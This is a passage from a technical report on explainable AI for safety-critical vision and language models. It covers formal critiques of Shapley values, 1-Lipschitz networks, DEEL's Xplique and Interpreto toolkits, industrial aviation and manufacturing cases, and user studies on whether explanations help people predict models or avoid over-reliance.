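Huang and Marques-Silva searched functions of three and four on/off variables and found further cases, including some where irrelevant features outrank relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of variables. In one example from *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), the irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

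These results concern exact Shapley values. The popular SHAP software adds approximation error. Huang and Marques-Silva found that SHAP put every pair of features in the correct order for only 3.5% of 3,200 predictions by small decision trees.

#### Objections and replies

One objection is that the examples are tiny and artificial. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) notes that exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for complex classifiers, and reports the same problems in publicly available classifiers. Another objection is that real models are usually continuous, whereas the outputs in the examples jump from one value to another. Létoffé and colleagues respond with a continuous model whose output can change only at a limited rate. Its relevant feature still gets a score of 0, and its irrelevant feature gets 0.5.

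Whether abductive relevance is the right standard is harder to settle. Feature B affects the output when A is off, and Shapley values take those cases into account because they explain how this output differs from the average. Some disagreements also disappear when both methods explain the same thing. If the toy detector required a score of 0.7, {M, E} would be the only abductive explanation. Shapley values for the score would still give the grass 0.25, more than the edges' 0.2, but Shapley values for the decision, with 1 for "runway" and 0 otherwise, would give the grass zero.

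In the example with A and B, by contrast, both methods explain the same output. The example refutes the common reading that a feature with a Shapley value of zero has no influence, but not the use of Shapley values to divide up a difference. Bilodeau and colleagues had already undermined that reading with a different argument.

#### A repaired score

The critics' own diagnosis has changed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames only the number that the calculation assigns to each set of features, which is usually the average output when those features are known. The proposed replacement is

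v(S) = 1 if S is enough to fix the decision, and 0 otherwise

With this change, a feature gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The score also works for classes that have no numerical order, such as "runway" and "taxiway". For the toy detector with its threshold of 0.5, the markings get 2/3, the edges and the grass get 1/6 each, and the sky gets 0.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) describes an implementation called nuSHAP. Checking whether a set suffices is hard for complex models, so nuSHAP can check it against a sample of inputs instead. The result then holds only for that sample, which removes much of the guarantee.

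Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features under nuSHAP and SHAP, using an overlap measure that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap was 0.00 for a convolutional network on MNIST, but 0.84 and 0.70 for two decision trees. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which fits the results for the network much better than those for the trees. On MNIST, nuSHAP was faster, taking 49 seconds compared with 281 for SHAP.

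### 1-Lipschitz networks

Engineers can build a guarantee into a network, so that the finished network needs no verifier. A 1-Lipschitz constraint does this by preventing the output from changing by more than the input does. If the score is 0.8 and the decision changes at 0, any change to the image of length less than 0.8 leaves the decision as it is.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, add a special training objective. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, training minimises

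(average f over class −1) − (average f over class +1) + λ · average of max(0, m − y·f(x))

The first two terms push the classes' scores apart. Because the score can't change faster than the image, the largest possible gap equals the smallest average distance needed to move the images of one class onto those of the other. Finding the pairing of images that minimises this distance is called *optimal transport*. The last term penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin m of it.

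For an ideal solution, Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient at an image points along the line to its partner in the other class. If the classes are far enough apart, the point

x − f(x) · ∇f(x)

also lies exactly on the decision boundary. With a score of 0.8 and a gradient of (0.6, 0.8), for example, the step is (−0.48, −0.64), which has a length of 0.8. The gradient map therefore shows which pixels would have to change to turn the image into one of the other class. In an ordinary network, the gradient tends to point to some nearby flaw in the boundary, and the map is full of specks. A trained network only approximates the ideal solution, so the statements about its gradient are approximate too, while the limit on how fast its score changes is exact.

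The measured gains for plain gradient maps were:

| Dataset | MuFidelity, constrained | MuFidelity, ordinary | Instability, constrained | Instability, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

These MuFidelity scores come from replacing pixels with random noise. With zeros instead, the ImageNet scores were 0.147 and 0.049, so the size of the gain depends on what replaces the pixels. A correlation of 0.24 is still weak. Not every method improved, either, as Grad-CAM scored slightly worse on the constrained ImageNet network than on the ordinary one.

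The constrained networks' gradient maps matched the regions people consider important more closely than the maps of more than 100 other networks did. Serrurier and colleagues take this as a sign that their networks rely less on spurious cues, but the comparison measures the maps' plausibility.

The constraint reduces accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet, a constrained ResNet50 reached 67% and an ordinary one 75%. Doubling the number of parameters to 50 million raised the constrained network's accuracy to 70%. On cats and dogs, the gap was only two points, 96% against 98%. Training takes three to six times as long, but the finished network runs about as fast as an ordinary one, and in an aircraft running speed matters more than training time.

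### How far the guarantees reach

These are the largest networks in the published experiments up to 2026:

| Approach | Largest network | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| EVA, full version | Small CIFAR-10 classifier | No allowed change flips the decision, if the bound is zero or less |
| EVA, hybrid version | VGG-16 on ImageNet | Nothing |
| Abductive explanations, exact | Small classifiers of digits, CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs | The set suffices within the region, and no pixel can leave it |
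| FAME | ResNet-2B, a benchmark network for CIFAR-10 | The set suffices within the region |
| Repaired Shapley values, sampled | Convolutional network on MNIST | Sufficiency for the sampled inputs only |
| 1-Lipschitz training | ResNet50 with 50 million parameters on ImageNet | A minimum distance from the image to the decision boundary |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe their ResNet-2B results as the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. However, those results are for CIFAR-10 images, which have only 32 × 32 pixels, far fewer than a landing camera records. The 1-Lipschitz guarantee scales to much larger networks because it needs no search, but the distance it certifies is small compared with the change snow makes to an image.

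All these guarantees describe the model's decision rule without showing that the rule is right. The proof that {M, G} suffices is correct, even though the detector is wrong to accept grass in place of edge lines. Somebody has to recognise that the rule is faulty. An applicant could then try to prove that a corrected detector gives the same answer whatever the ground beside the runway looks like. But the proof would need a pixel-level description of every form this ground can take, and nobody has been able to write such a description even for the runway.

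## The Xplique toolkit and its industrial use

DEEL's Python toolkit Xplique implements most of the attribution methods and several of the metrics described so far, so an engineer who wants a heatmap doesn't have to program RISE or HSIC from the papers.

### From side project to DEEL library

DEEL's explainability work began on 31 October 2019 with seven team members, a doctoral student and two researchers. Its aims, according to a DEEL presentation (2021), were to study questions that other researchers had neglected and to produce software and tutorials for evaluating existing techniques on the partners' industrial use cases.

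Xplique started separately, as a side project of Thomas Fel. Members of DEEL, notably Lucas Hervier and Antonin Poché, then helped to extend it, according to its page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages (*Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*). Fel was writing a thesis in Toulouse under Thomas Serre, and Fel and colleagues also list Fel at SNCF's research and innovation department. The first release, 0.1.0, dates from June 2021. A year later, *Xplique A Deep Learning Explainability Toolbox* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) listed affiliations at ANITI, IRT Saint Exupéry, Brown University, SNCF and the engineering firm Scalian. The MIT licence lets anyone use and change the code, including in commercial products, but provides no warranty.

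The toolkit has grown since the 2022 paper:

| Module | 2022 paper | Version 1.4.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | More than 14 methods | 16 methods, plus FORGrad, which filters gradient maps |
| Metrics | Several, as part of the attribution module | Deletion, insertion, MuFidelity, average stability, MeGe, ReCo |
| Concepts | CAV and TCAV | CAV, TCAV and CRAFT |
| Feature visualisation | Neurons, channels, layers and directions | The same, plus MACO |
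| Examples | None | Nine methods |

The example-based module explains an output by retrieving images from a dataset. It can find the most similar images, similar images with a different label (counterfactuals), or a few images that represent the whole set (prototypes). If the images most similar to a landing frame all show mown grass, the engineer has a reason to test whether the model relies on the grass. Retrieval requires a definition of "similar" but no baseline, and the retrieved images may share many features besides the one that affected the output.

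Xplique's inclusion of a method is not a recommendation. Its list of methods includes Guided Backprop, whose heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, but omits EVA, which Fel helped to develop. The metrics list lacks ROAD and the randomisation test, although one of the tutorials covers sanity checks.

### One study from start to finish

Suppose that an engineer has a network that classifies camera frames as "runway" or "taxiway", and wants to know what it relies on.

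To use Xplique, an engineer first connects the model to it. A TensorFlow network works directly, but a PyTorch network needs a wrapper, partly because TensorFlow normally puts an image's colour channels last and PyTorch puts them first. DEEL's *PyTorch's model with Xplique* explains that the engineer supplies images in TensorFlow's order and the wrapper rearranges them. By default, the wrapper does this only if it finds a two-dimensional convolution layer in the network. For any other network that expects channels first, the engineer has to set the option by hand.

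KernelSHAP, LIME, occlusion and RISE also accept any function that turns inputs into scores. The PyPI page doesn't list this option for Sobol or HSIC attribution, even though those are black-box methods too.

The engineer next chooses which output to explain. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which converts raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "runway" and 1 for "taxiway", and hiding a patch of tarmac lowers the taxiway score to 0 without changing the runway score. The probability of "runway" then rises from 73% to 88%. A heatmap of the probability would mark the tarmac as evidence against a runway, while a heatmap of the raw score would give it zero. Both are correct, so the engineer has to report which output the heatmap explains. In TensorFlow, the engineer can get the raw scores by pointing a white-box method at an earlier layer. This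 doesn't work for PyTorch models, so their users have to remove the softmax first.

In their slides, Fel and colleagues advise always using several methods, and say that Sobol, RISE, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad work in more cases than the others. The engineer also chooses a baseline or, for Sobol, a function that alters the hidden patches, for example by blurring them or painting in new content.

Computing the heatmaps then takes two lines of code, but the default settings affect the result. Most gradient methods give a separate value to each colour channel, and Xplique combines the three into one. According to the release notes copied by the software security service Safety, it usually takes their mean, but for the plain gradient it takes the maximum. If the values for a pixel are 0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue, the mean is 0 and the maximum is 0.3, so two heatmaps can differ because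 of this setting alone.

A distant runway needs a finer grid of patches, which can exhaust the computer's memory. HSIC attribution originally built a table with one entry for each combination of patch and pair of runs. With 1,536 runs, the table holds about 116 million numbers for a 7 × 7 grid and 1.8 billion for a 28 × 28 grid. A later release added an option to process the patches in batches.

Fel and colleagues recommend clipping a heatmap's most extreme values before displaying it, because one very bright pixel can otherwise set the colour scale and make the rest look black. Clipping changes only the picture, but reviewers see that picture, so the record should include the cut-off.

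The engineer can now score the heatmaps with the deletion metric, which takes the same model, images and labels and returns one number per attribution method. According to Hervier and Poché (2024), each of the toolkit's attribution metrics supports several baselines. This is useful because occlusion with black patches has an advantage when deletion also paints pixels black. MeGe and ReCo take more work because they need several trained models.

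Xplique's metrics have had bugs. MuFidelity, for example, did not work properly on tabular and time-series data until a fix in the 1.3 series. Anyone who reports a score should therefore give the Xplique version along with the formula and settings.

The study ends with a comparison across methods, metrics and baselines. Fel and colleagues warn against confirmation bias at this stage. One safeguard is to choose the methods and settings before looking at any heatmap. If the methods still give different results for the grass, the engineer can replace the grass in a set of images and rerun the network.

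### Why a detector needs a different target

A classifier returns its scores in a fixed order, so the engineer can track the "runway" score from one masked image to the next. A detector, however, returns many boxes in no consistent order. The third box may surround the runway in the original image and a hangar in the masked one, so comparing their scores would be meaningless.

DEEL's *Object detection with Xplique* describes the solution, which extends the approach of D-RISE to most other attribution methods. The engineer picks one detection as the reference. For every masked image, Xplique compares all the new boxes with it and keeps the most similar:

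score = overlap × objectness × class similarity

The overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and objectness is the detector's confidence that the new box contains an object. Suppose that a masked image yields two boxes:

| | Overlap | Objectness | Class similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Box B | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

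Xplique matches the reference to box A and uses 0.68 as the output for this mask. Gradient methods don't alter the image, so they take the gradient of the score without any matching.

The engineer can also explain the box's position, objectness or class separately, but the overlap stays in the formula because without it the explanation might switch to a different object. For small objects, even a slight shift of the box greatly reduces the overlap. Moving a 200 × 40 pixel box down by 2 pixels leaves an overlap of 0.90 with the old box, while the same shift leaves only 0.33 for a 20 × 4 pixel box. A heatmap for a distant runway may therefore mostly show what shifts the box slightly, even when the engineer asked about the class. Xplique accepts a custom overlap formula, which could be more tolerant of small shifts.

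According to the documentation, users should also leave out non-maximum suppression, the final step in which many detectors discard overlapping boxes. The explanation then covers the network but not this step, so a heatmap will not reveal a fault caused by discarding the right box.

Other tasks need their own targets:

- **Segmentation:** the network assigns a class to every pixel, so there is no single score to explain. The engineer uses helper functions to build a target that selects the part of the output to explain.
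- **Regression:** the network returns numbers, such as the coordinates of a runway corner, and the engineer explains them one at a time. DEEL once handled several together by measuring the average absolute difference between the outputs and their targets. But an absolute value has no gradient at zero, which is exactly where the calculation starts if the target is the model's own prediction. Gradient methods failed, so DEEL went back to explaining single outputs.
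- **Time series:** Xplique identifies these by the shape of the data. One tutorial explains a temperature forecast for the next 24 hours from 48 hours of weather records. RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP support time series, but in version 1.4.0 Sobol and HSIC attribution did not yet.

Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop are unavailable for detection and segmentation. An engineer who follows the advice to combine Sobol, RISE, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad therefore has to drop Grad-CAM when moving from a runway classifier to a runway detector.

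### Present condition and alternatives

As of April 2026, the latest Xplique release on the package index piwheels was 1.5.2, from 24 February. The developers published nothing for 16 months after version 1.4.0, then published three releases in one month.

With version 1.4.0, the developers warned that some Xplique methods may not work as expected with Keras 3, which TensorFlow 2.16 introduced. Keras is the part of TensorFlow in which engineers usually define their networks. The developers recommended TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier while they worked on a fix. It would be sensible to test version 1.5.2 with Keras 3 before relying on it, by running it on a model with a known formula, such as the toy detector, and comparing the results with values worked out by hand.

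PyTorch support is partial. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Guided Backprop and Deconvolution don't work through the wrapper, and TCAV and feature visualisation require TensorFlow. CRAFT has a PyTorch version.

For a PyTorch network, the natural alternative is Captum (*Model Interpretability for PyTorch*), which covers images, text and other data without a wrapper. Quantus suits an engineer who already has heatmaps and wants to evaluate them. Xplique's advantage, particularly for TensorFlow users, is that it includes both the methods and metrics from Toulouse and the standard ones.

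#### Interpreto, for language models

Some of the same people later built *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a separate library for language models, from early classifiers to models that generate text. IRT Saint Exupéry led the work with ANITI under the DEEL and FOR programmes, and names Ampère, Renault, Thales and Scienta Lab as industrial partners. *Interpreto* (2026) was later among the demonstrations at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. PyPI's *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs* lists it under the MIT licence, which Xplique also uses.

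Interpreto has ten attribution methods, including Sobol attribution, and measures fidelity by insertion and deletion. The engineer chooses whether to score words, sentences or tokens, the smaller units that the model processes. A model that generates text makes a separate prediction for each new token, so a 12-word question and a 10-word answer have 120 attributions if the engineer scores words. The engineer selects one word of the answer to see which words of the question influenced it.

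The library's main addition is a complete procedure for extracting concepts with NMF or a sparse autoencoder, labelling them, and scoring their importance. Poché and colleagues illustrate it with an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible, but several predictions are wrong. The concepts suggest that the model confuses "fear" with "sadness", and an ordinary check of the data then traces the errors to two data sources with different class numbering.

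They also warn that when nobody can interpret a concept, the fault may lie in the model, the extraction or the label, and there is no reliable way to tell which. They advise treating explanations as diagnostic evidence and confirming them with other tests.

### Documented industrial uses

Some of the public material demonstrates the software instead of reporting an industrial result. In April 2024, Hervier and Poché demonstrated HSIC attribution on a PyTorch segmentation model, and CRAFT together with MACO. They also planned a thorough user guide, an evaluation on several criteria and more use cases.

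Researchers at Airbus and SNCF helped develop some of the methods, but the published tests of EVA and FAME used no images from an aircraft or a train.

#### Finding the runway

The closest case to the runway example is *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026), which trains a vision transformer to locate key points of the runway. It uses a later version of LARD, a dataset of runway images from the pilot's direction of view. *LARD* (2023), which DEEL supported, first described the dataset. EASA expects developers to provide learning assurance, meaning planned activities that give confidence in the data, training and verification. The 2026 study proposes that a model should at least separate content, such as the structure of the runway, from style, such as the look of a particular image source.

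The method uses sparse coding, a form of dictionary learning, to describe the model's activations with 512 concepts, or "atoms". In visualisations, the content atoms followed the runway's structure and the style atoms followed the images' appearance. The part of the network that calculates the key points put almost all its weight on content atoms.

That is encouraging, but an atom's contribution also depends on how much of it is present in the image, so a style atom with a small weight could still matter. The grass is also hard to classify. It is part of the scene's appearance, but it could end up in a content atom if its straight border helps the model find the runway's edge.

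The practical result is a proposed monitor that tracks the atoms during flight and flags images outside the model's scope. Using only 34 atoms, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset made from the runway images. This means that, given one image from outside the scope and one from inside, the monitor gives the outside image the higher alarm score 96% of the time. AUROC doesn't measure the rate of false or missed alarms, which depends on the threshold the engineer sets.

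#### Sorting notices to pilots

A NOTAM is a notice with information about a flight route, such as a runway closure. Each has a Qcode, a category that lets people search and filter the notices. Thales wanted a program that predicts the Qcode from the message alone. *Explainable prediction of Qcodes for NOTAMs using column generation* comes from DEEL's Québec side, whose industrial partners included Thales, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier.

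The researchers used a program that learns logical rules, which directly show the reason for each prediction, rather than explaining a neural network after training it. To be about as accurate as standard machine learning, the program had to return a short list of Qcodes instead of one. A person then makes the final choice with the rules in view. The demand for explanations therefore changed the design from an automatic classifier to an aid for a human. In the researchers' judgement, this is better than trusting an unexplained answer.

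Mussot and colleagues (2026) returned to NOTAMs in a case study using Interpreto. One of the study's authors works at Thales Avionics. Poché and colleagues cite the study as a sign that Interpreto is practical in industry, but they do not describe what the explanations revealed.

#### Inspecting welds at Renault

Renault's case comes from Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI that began in January 2021 with 13 companies and research organisations. Cameras on the production line photograph each weld, and a network classifies it as normal or defective. Renault wants to reduce the number of welds that an operator has to inspect. *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* opens the task to outside teams as a public test problem. It does not report on the use of explanations in the factory. Heatmaps could show whether a network responds to the weld or to the metal around it. An operator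 can also inspect a doubtful weld, which is not an option for a rare landing condition.

In IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems*, the benefits Renault describes come from two data tools, DebiAI and Pixano. They help engineers find and visualise relevant data, and Renault's manufacturing department has launched a plan to make such visualisations available across the group.

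## Do explanations help people predict a model or find its faults?

Published accounts of industrial use contain little evidence on whether the explanations helped anyone. Fidelity scores can't provide that evidence, because computing them involves no people. Some researchers therefore measure usefulness directly, by comparing how well people do a task with and without explanations.

### Predicting the model's answer for a new image

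In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study from the DEEL project, Colin, Fel and colleagues took the view that people understand a model if they can predict its answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers recruited 1,150 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Six groups also saw heatmaps for the study images, each group's made by a different attribution method, and another group saw none. To check whether any extra picture would make people more attentive, a control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each image, made by an algorithm that didn't use the model. Nobody saw heatmaps during the test, because a heatmap that merely encoded the answer would have let participants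 guess correctly without learning anything about the model.

The usefulness of a method after K examples is

Utility-K = (share of correct predictions after training with explanations) / (share of correct predictions after training without)

A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios, and the published scores match their plain average. In one task, participants who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the model's answers in the three sessions. Those without heatmaps predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, so the utility score is 1.34.

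One task tested whether people could spot a bias in a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another used leaves from two plant families that people can't distinguish by shape, so participants had to learn the model's strategy. The third focused on the errors of a ResNet50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the model's answers were wrong, so participants who named the right animal instead of predicting the model's answer would score 50%.

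About 240 people per task passed the attention checks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over having no heatmap:

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
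| Control map, made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Some heatmaps clearly helped people detect the bias, and some helped with the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. The plain gradient was among the worst methods for the huskies and among the best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps show fine details such as leaf veins well but break up a large area such as snow.

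Scores from different tasks are hard to compare. Participants without heatmaps already predicted 70% to 79% of the answers for leaves, so even perfect predictions there would have given a utility of only 1.33, compared with 1.63 for the huskies.

#### Why fidelity did not predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues checked whether the deletion metric could have predicted these results. They found a weak and possibly negative relation between deletion scores and utility. The least useful methods for the huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores.

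A manufacturer can't use a good deletion score as evidence that a heatmap will help its users. Fidelity may still matter, though, because the comparison covers only six methods and one metric, and that metric has weaknesses. In two of the three tasks, participants also did slightly worse with the control maps than with no map, which suggests that a picture unrelated to the model can mislead.

A heatmap's simplicity was not a much better predictor of its usefulness. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies, but there was no clear pattern for the leaves. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If heatmaps highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know what about the ears determines the model's answer.

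This explanation remains a hypothesis because there was only one task in which all the heatmaps failed. CRAFT, which is meant to supply the missing features, helped people in two of three tasks, so adding concepts isn't always enough. Fel later concluded that attribution methods are sufficient for identifying biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones. The participants were lay people, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may benefit from different explanations.

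### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

The husky result seems encouraging for engineers looking for spurious cues, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted their own cues by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

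To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share of answers that changed to the class associated with the cue. They called a network spurious if this share was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1. For a runway classifier, an engineer could add mown grass to 100 frames that the network labels "taxiway". If 90 of the labels changed to "runway", the share would be 0.9.

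Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps using the similarity index SSIM. For hand X-rays with the hospital tag, the results were:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
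| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, and only somewhat less clearly when the network did not. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound network.

The untagged images simulate the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to examine images without it, so no heatmap can mark it. The two networks' heatmaps did look different, except with Guided Backprop. But that would hardly help the engineer, who has no normal network for comparison, and the difference doesn't reveal the tag. With the blurred background, all the attribution methods performed poorly even when the testers knew what to look for.

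When the testers supplied the cue as a concept, TCAV detected the model's reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the spurious classifier, the median answers were:

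| Explanation | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but the only group that clearly rejected the classifier was the one that had been warned and given TCAV. Showing unwarned people the most influential training images also lowered their rating of the normal classifier from 4 to 3, so part of the doubt had nothing to do with the cue.

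#### Why heatmaps have sometimes succeeded

Heatmaps have nevertheless exposed cues that models actually use. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used them to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse pictures. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), had learned to read the facial expressions of the people questioning him.

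The conditions were more favourable than in the tests with planted cues. The source tag was compact and visible, and it appeared in the pictures whose heatmaps the researchers examined. The researchers also grouped large numbers of heatmaps automatically, which makes an unusual pattern easier to notice. They then confirmed their suspicion by changing the pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse. A test like this rules out the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

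In the runway example, the grass appears in nearly every frame, so a heatmap has a fair chance of drawing attention to it. A slight blur from one particular camera would be much harder to find, because it affects the whole image and people may not recognise it as a feature.

The matter is not entirely settled. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods on unknown cues and gives a more hopeful assessment of some methods' ability to reveal them.

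### Language models in place of participants

Testing one heatmap method on one task cost Colin and colleagues about $50, but comparing many methods across many models would still require thousands of people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), another DEEL study, therefore replaced the participants with language models, called "simulators" in the paper.

They explained text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. The simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with the most important concepts for each class. It then usually sees examples with the classifier's answers, and sometimes the concepts behind each answer. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts without explanations, and its score is the share it gets right.

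The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7. NMF, the factorisation used in CRAFT, ranked first overall. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent concepts. Concepts from principal component analysis ranked below having no explanation. Three simulators, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, gave similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments. The simulators' scores tended to rise with fidelity, unlike utility in the heatmap study, although concepts and heatmaps have different fidelity metrics.

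Agreement between simulators doesn't show that people would agree with them. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof human participants would produce the same ranking. They cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), in which language models reproduced most conclusions of one user study. But that study concerned counterfactual and causal explanations rather than concepts, and the results varied by language model.

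#### How a simulator can ignore the explanation

When the class names were visible, explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's score. GPT-4o-mini could recognise a surgeon from a biography and answer "surgeon" without using the concepts. Poché and colleagues therefore also ran tests that replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". In those tests, explanations clearly helped.

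Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found problems with both versions. They chose test texts on which the classifier was wrong half the time, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given the class names but no examples or explanations. Even a simulator that was right on every text the classifier labelled correctly would have to match 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 0.7. Simulators presumably match these errors because the same texts are hard for both. Adding explanations raised the scores little. For one group of professions, a method that described dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" scored the same as one that used "scholarship" and "professor".

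Hiding the class names created a different loophole. The researchers added an explanation that gives the class name as the concept, so "Class_0" comes with the concept "surgeon". They designed it to contain no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method because it revealed the hidden names to the simulator.

They recommend including this empty explanation as a control, testing several simulators, and using tasks that a language model can't easily solve on its own. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task without them. For now, simulators seem suited to choosing which methods to test on people, but not to showing that an explanation helps an operator.

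### Operators and over-reliance

An operator usually sees the explanation while deciding whether to accept an output. This creates a risk of over-reliance, in which the operator accepts a wrong output.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people monitoring drones for cyberattacks, measures reliance on the AI by recording each decision before and after the operator uses the system. One of its measures, relative self-reliance, is the share of cases in which the operator kept the correct decision, out of those where the operator was initially right and the AI was wrong. Suppose a weld inspector has 20 such cases. If the inspector keeps the correct judgement in 15 of them without heatmaps but in only 10 with heatmaps, self-reliance falls from 0.75 to 0.50, and the heatmaps have increased over-reliance.

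#### Inspectors and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran two randomised experiments with professionals. Factory workers at Siemens looked for defects in electronic products, and 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and half of the groups also saw a heatmap:

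| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Correct AI outputs followed (%) | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled (%) | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and faultless items, rose in both experiments, and neither group needed more time. The workers with heatmaps also became better at catching the AI's mistakes. The radiologists followed the AI more often when it was right but overruled it less often when it was wrong, although Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that decrease.

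One possible reason is that the workers had a picture of a faultless product beside each image, so they could check the highlighted spot against it. Radiologists have no such reference for a patient's lungs. If this is right, a heatmap is safer when the operator has an independent way to check the spot it highlights.

Other studies also give mixed results. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps. Heatmaps more often made no difference than helped, and harm was not uncommon. They could lead people to assume that the AI was right even when it was wrong or uncertain. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) studied inspectors in a simulated chocolate factory. Highlights made the inspectors faster, but the effect on errors depended heavily on whether the AI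 and its highlights were accurate.

#### Air traffic controllers and pilots

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experts and 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. An algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft that were on course to come too close to each other. Participants saw the proposed solution alone in one condition, and in the other they also saw a heatmap of the alternatives the algorithm had explored, with safe routes in green and unsafe ones in red. The heatmap shows possible actions, so the study's results don't transfer directly to attribution methods.

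Electrical recordings of brain activity indicated that controllers had a lower mental workload with the heatmap (p = 0.034), and they were more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048). They did not think it improved their performance more than the plain display did. The study measured neither the quality of their decisions nor how often they accepted bad advice. In interviews, controllers worried about over-reliance, and experts warned that the heatmap could clutter the screen and hide critical information. A lower workload does not necessarily make a tool safer, so this result can't replace a test of how controllers respond to wrong advice.

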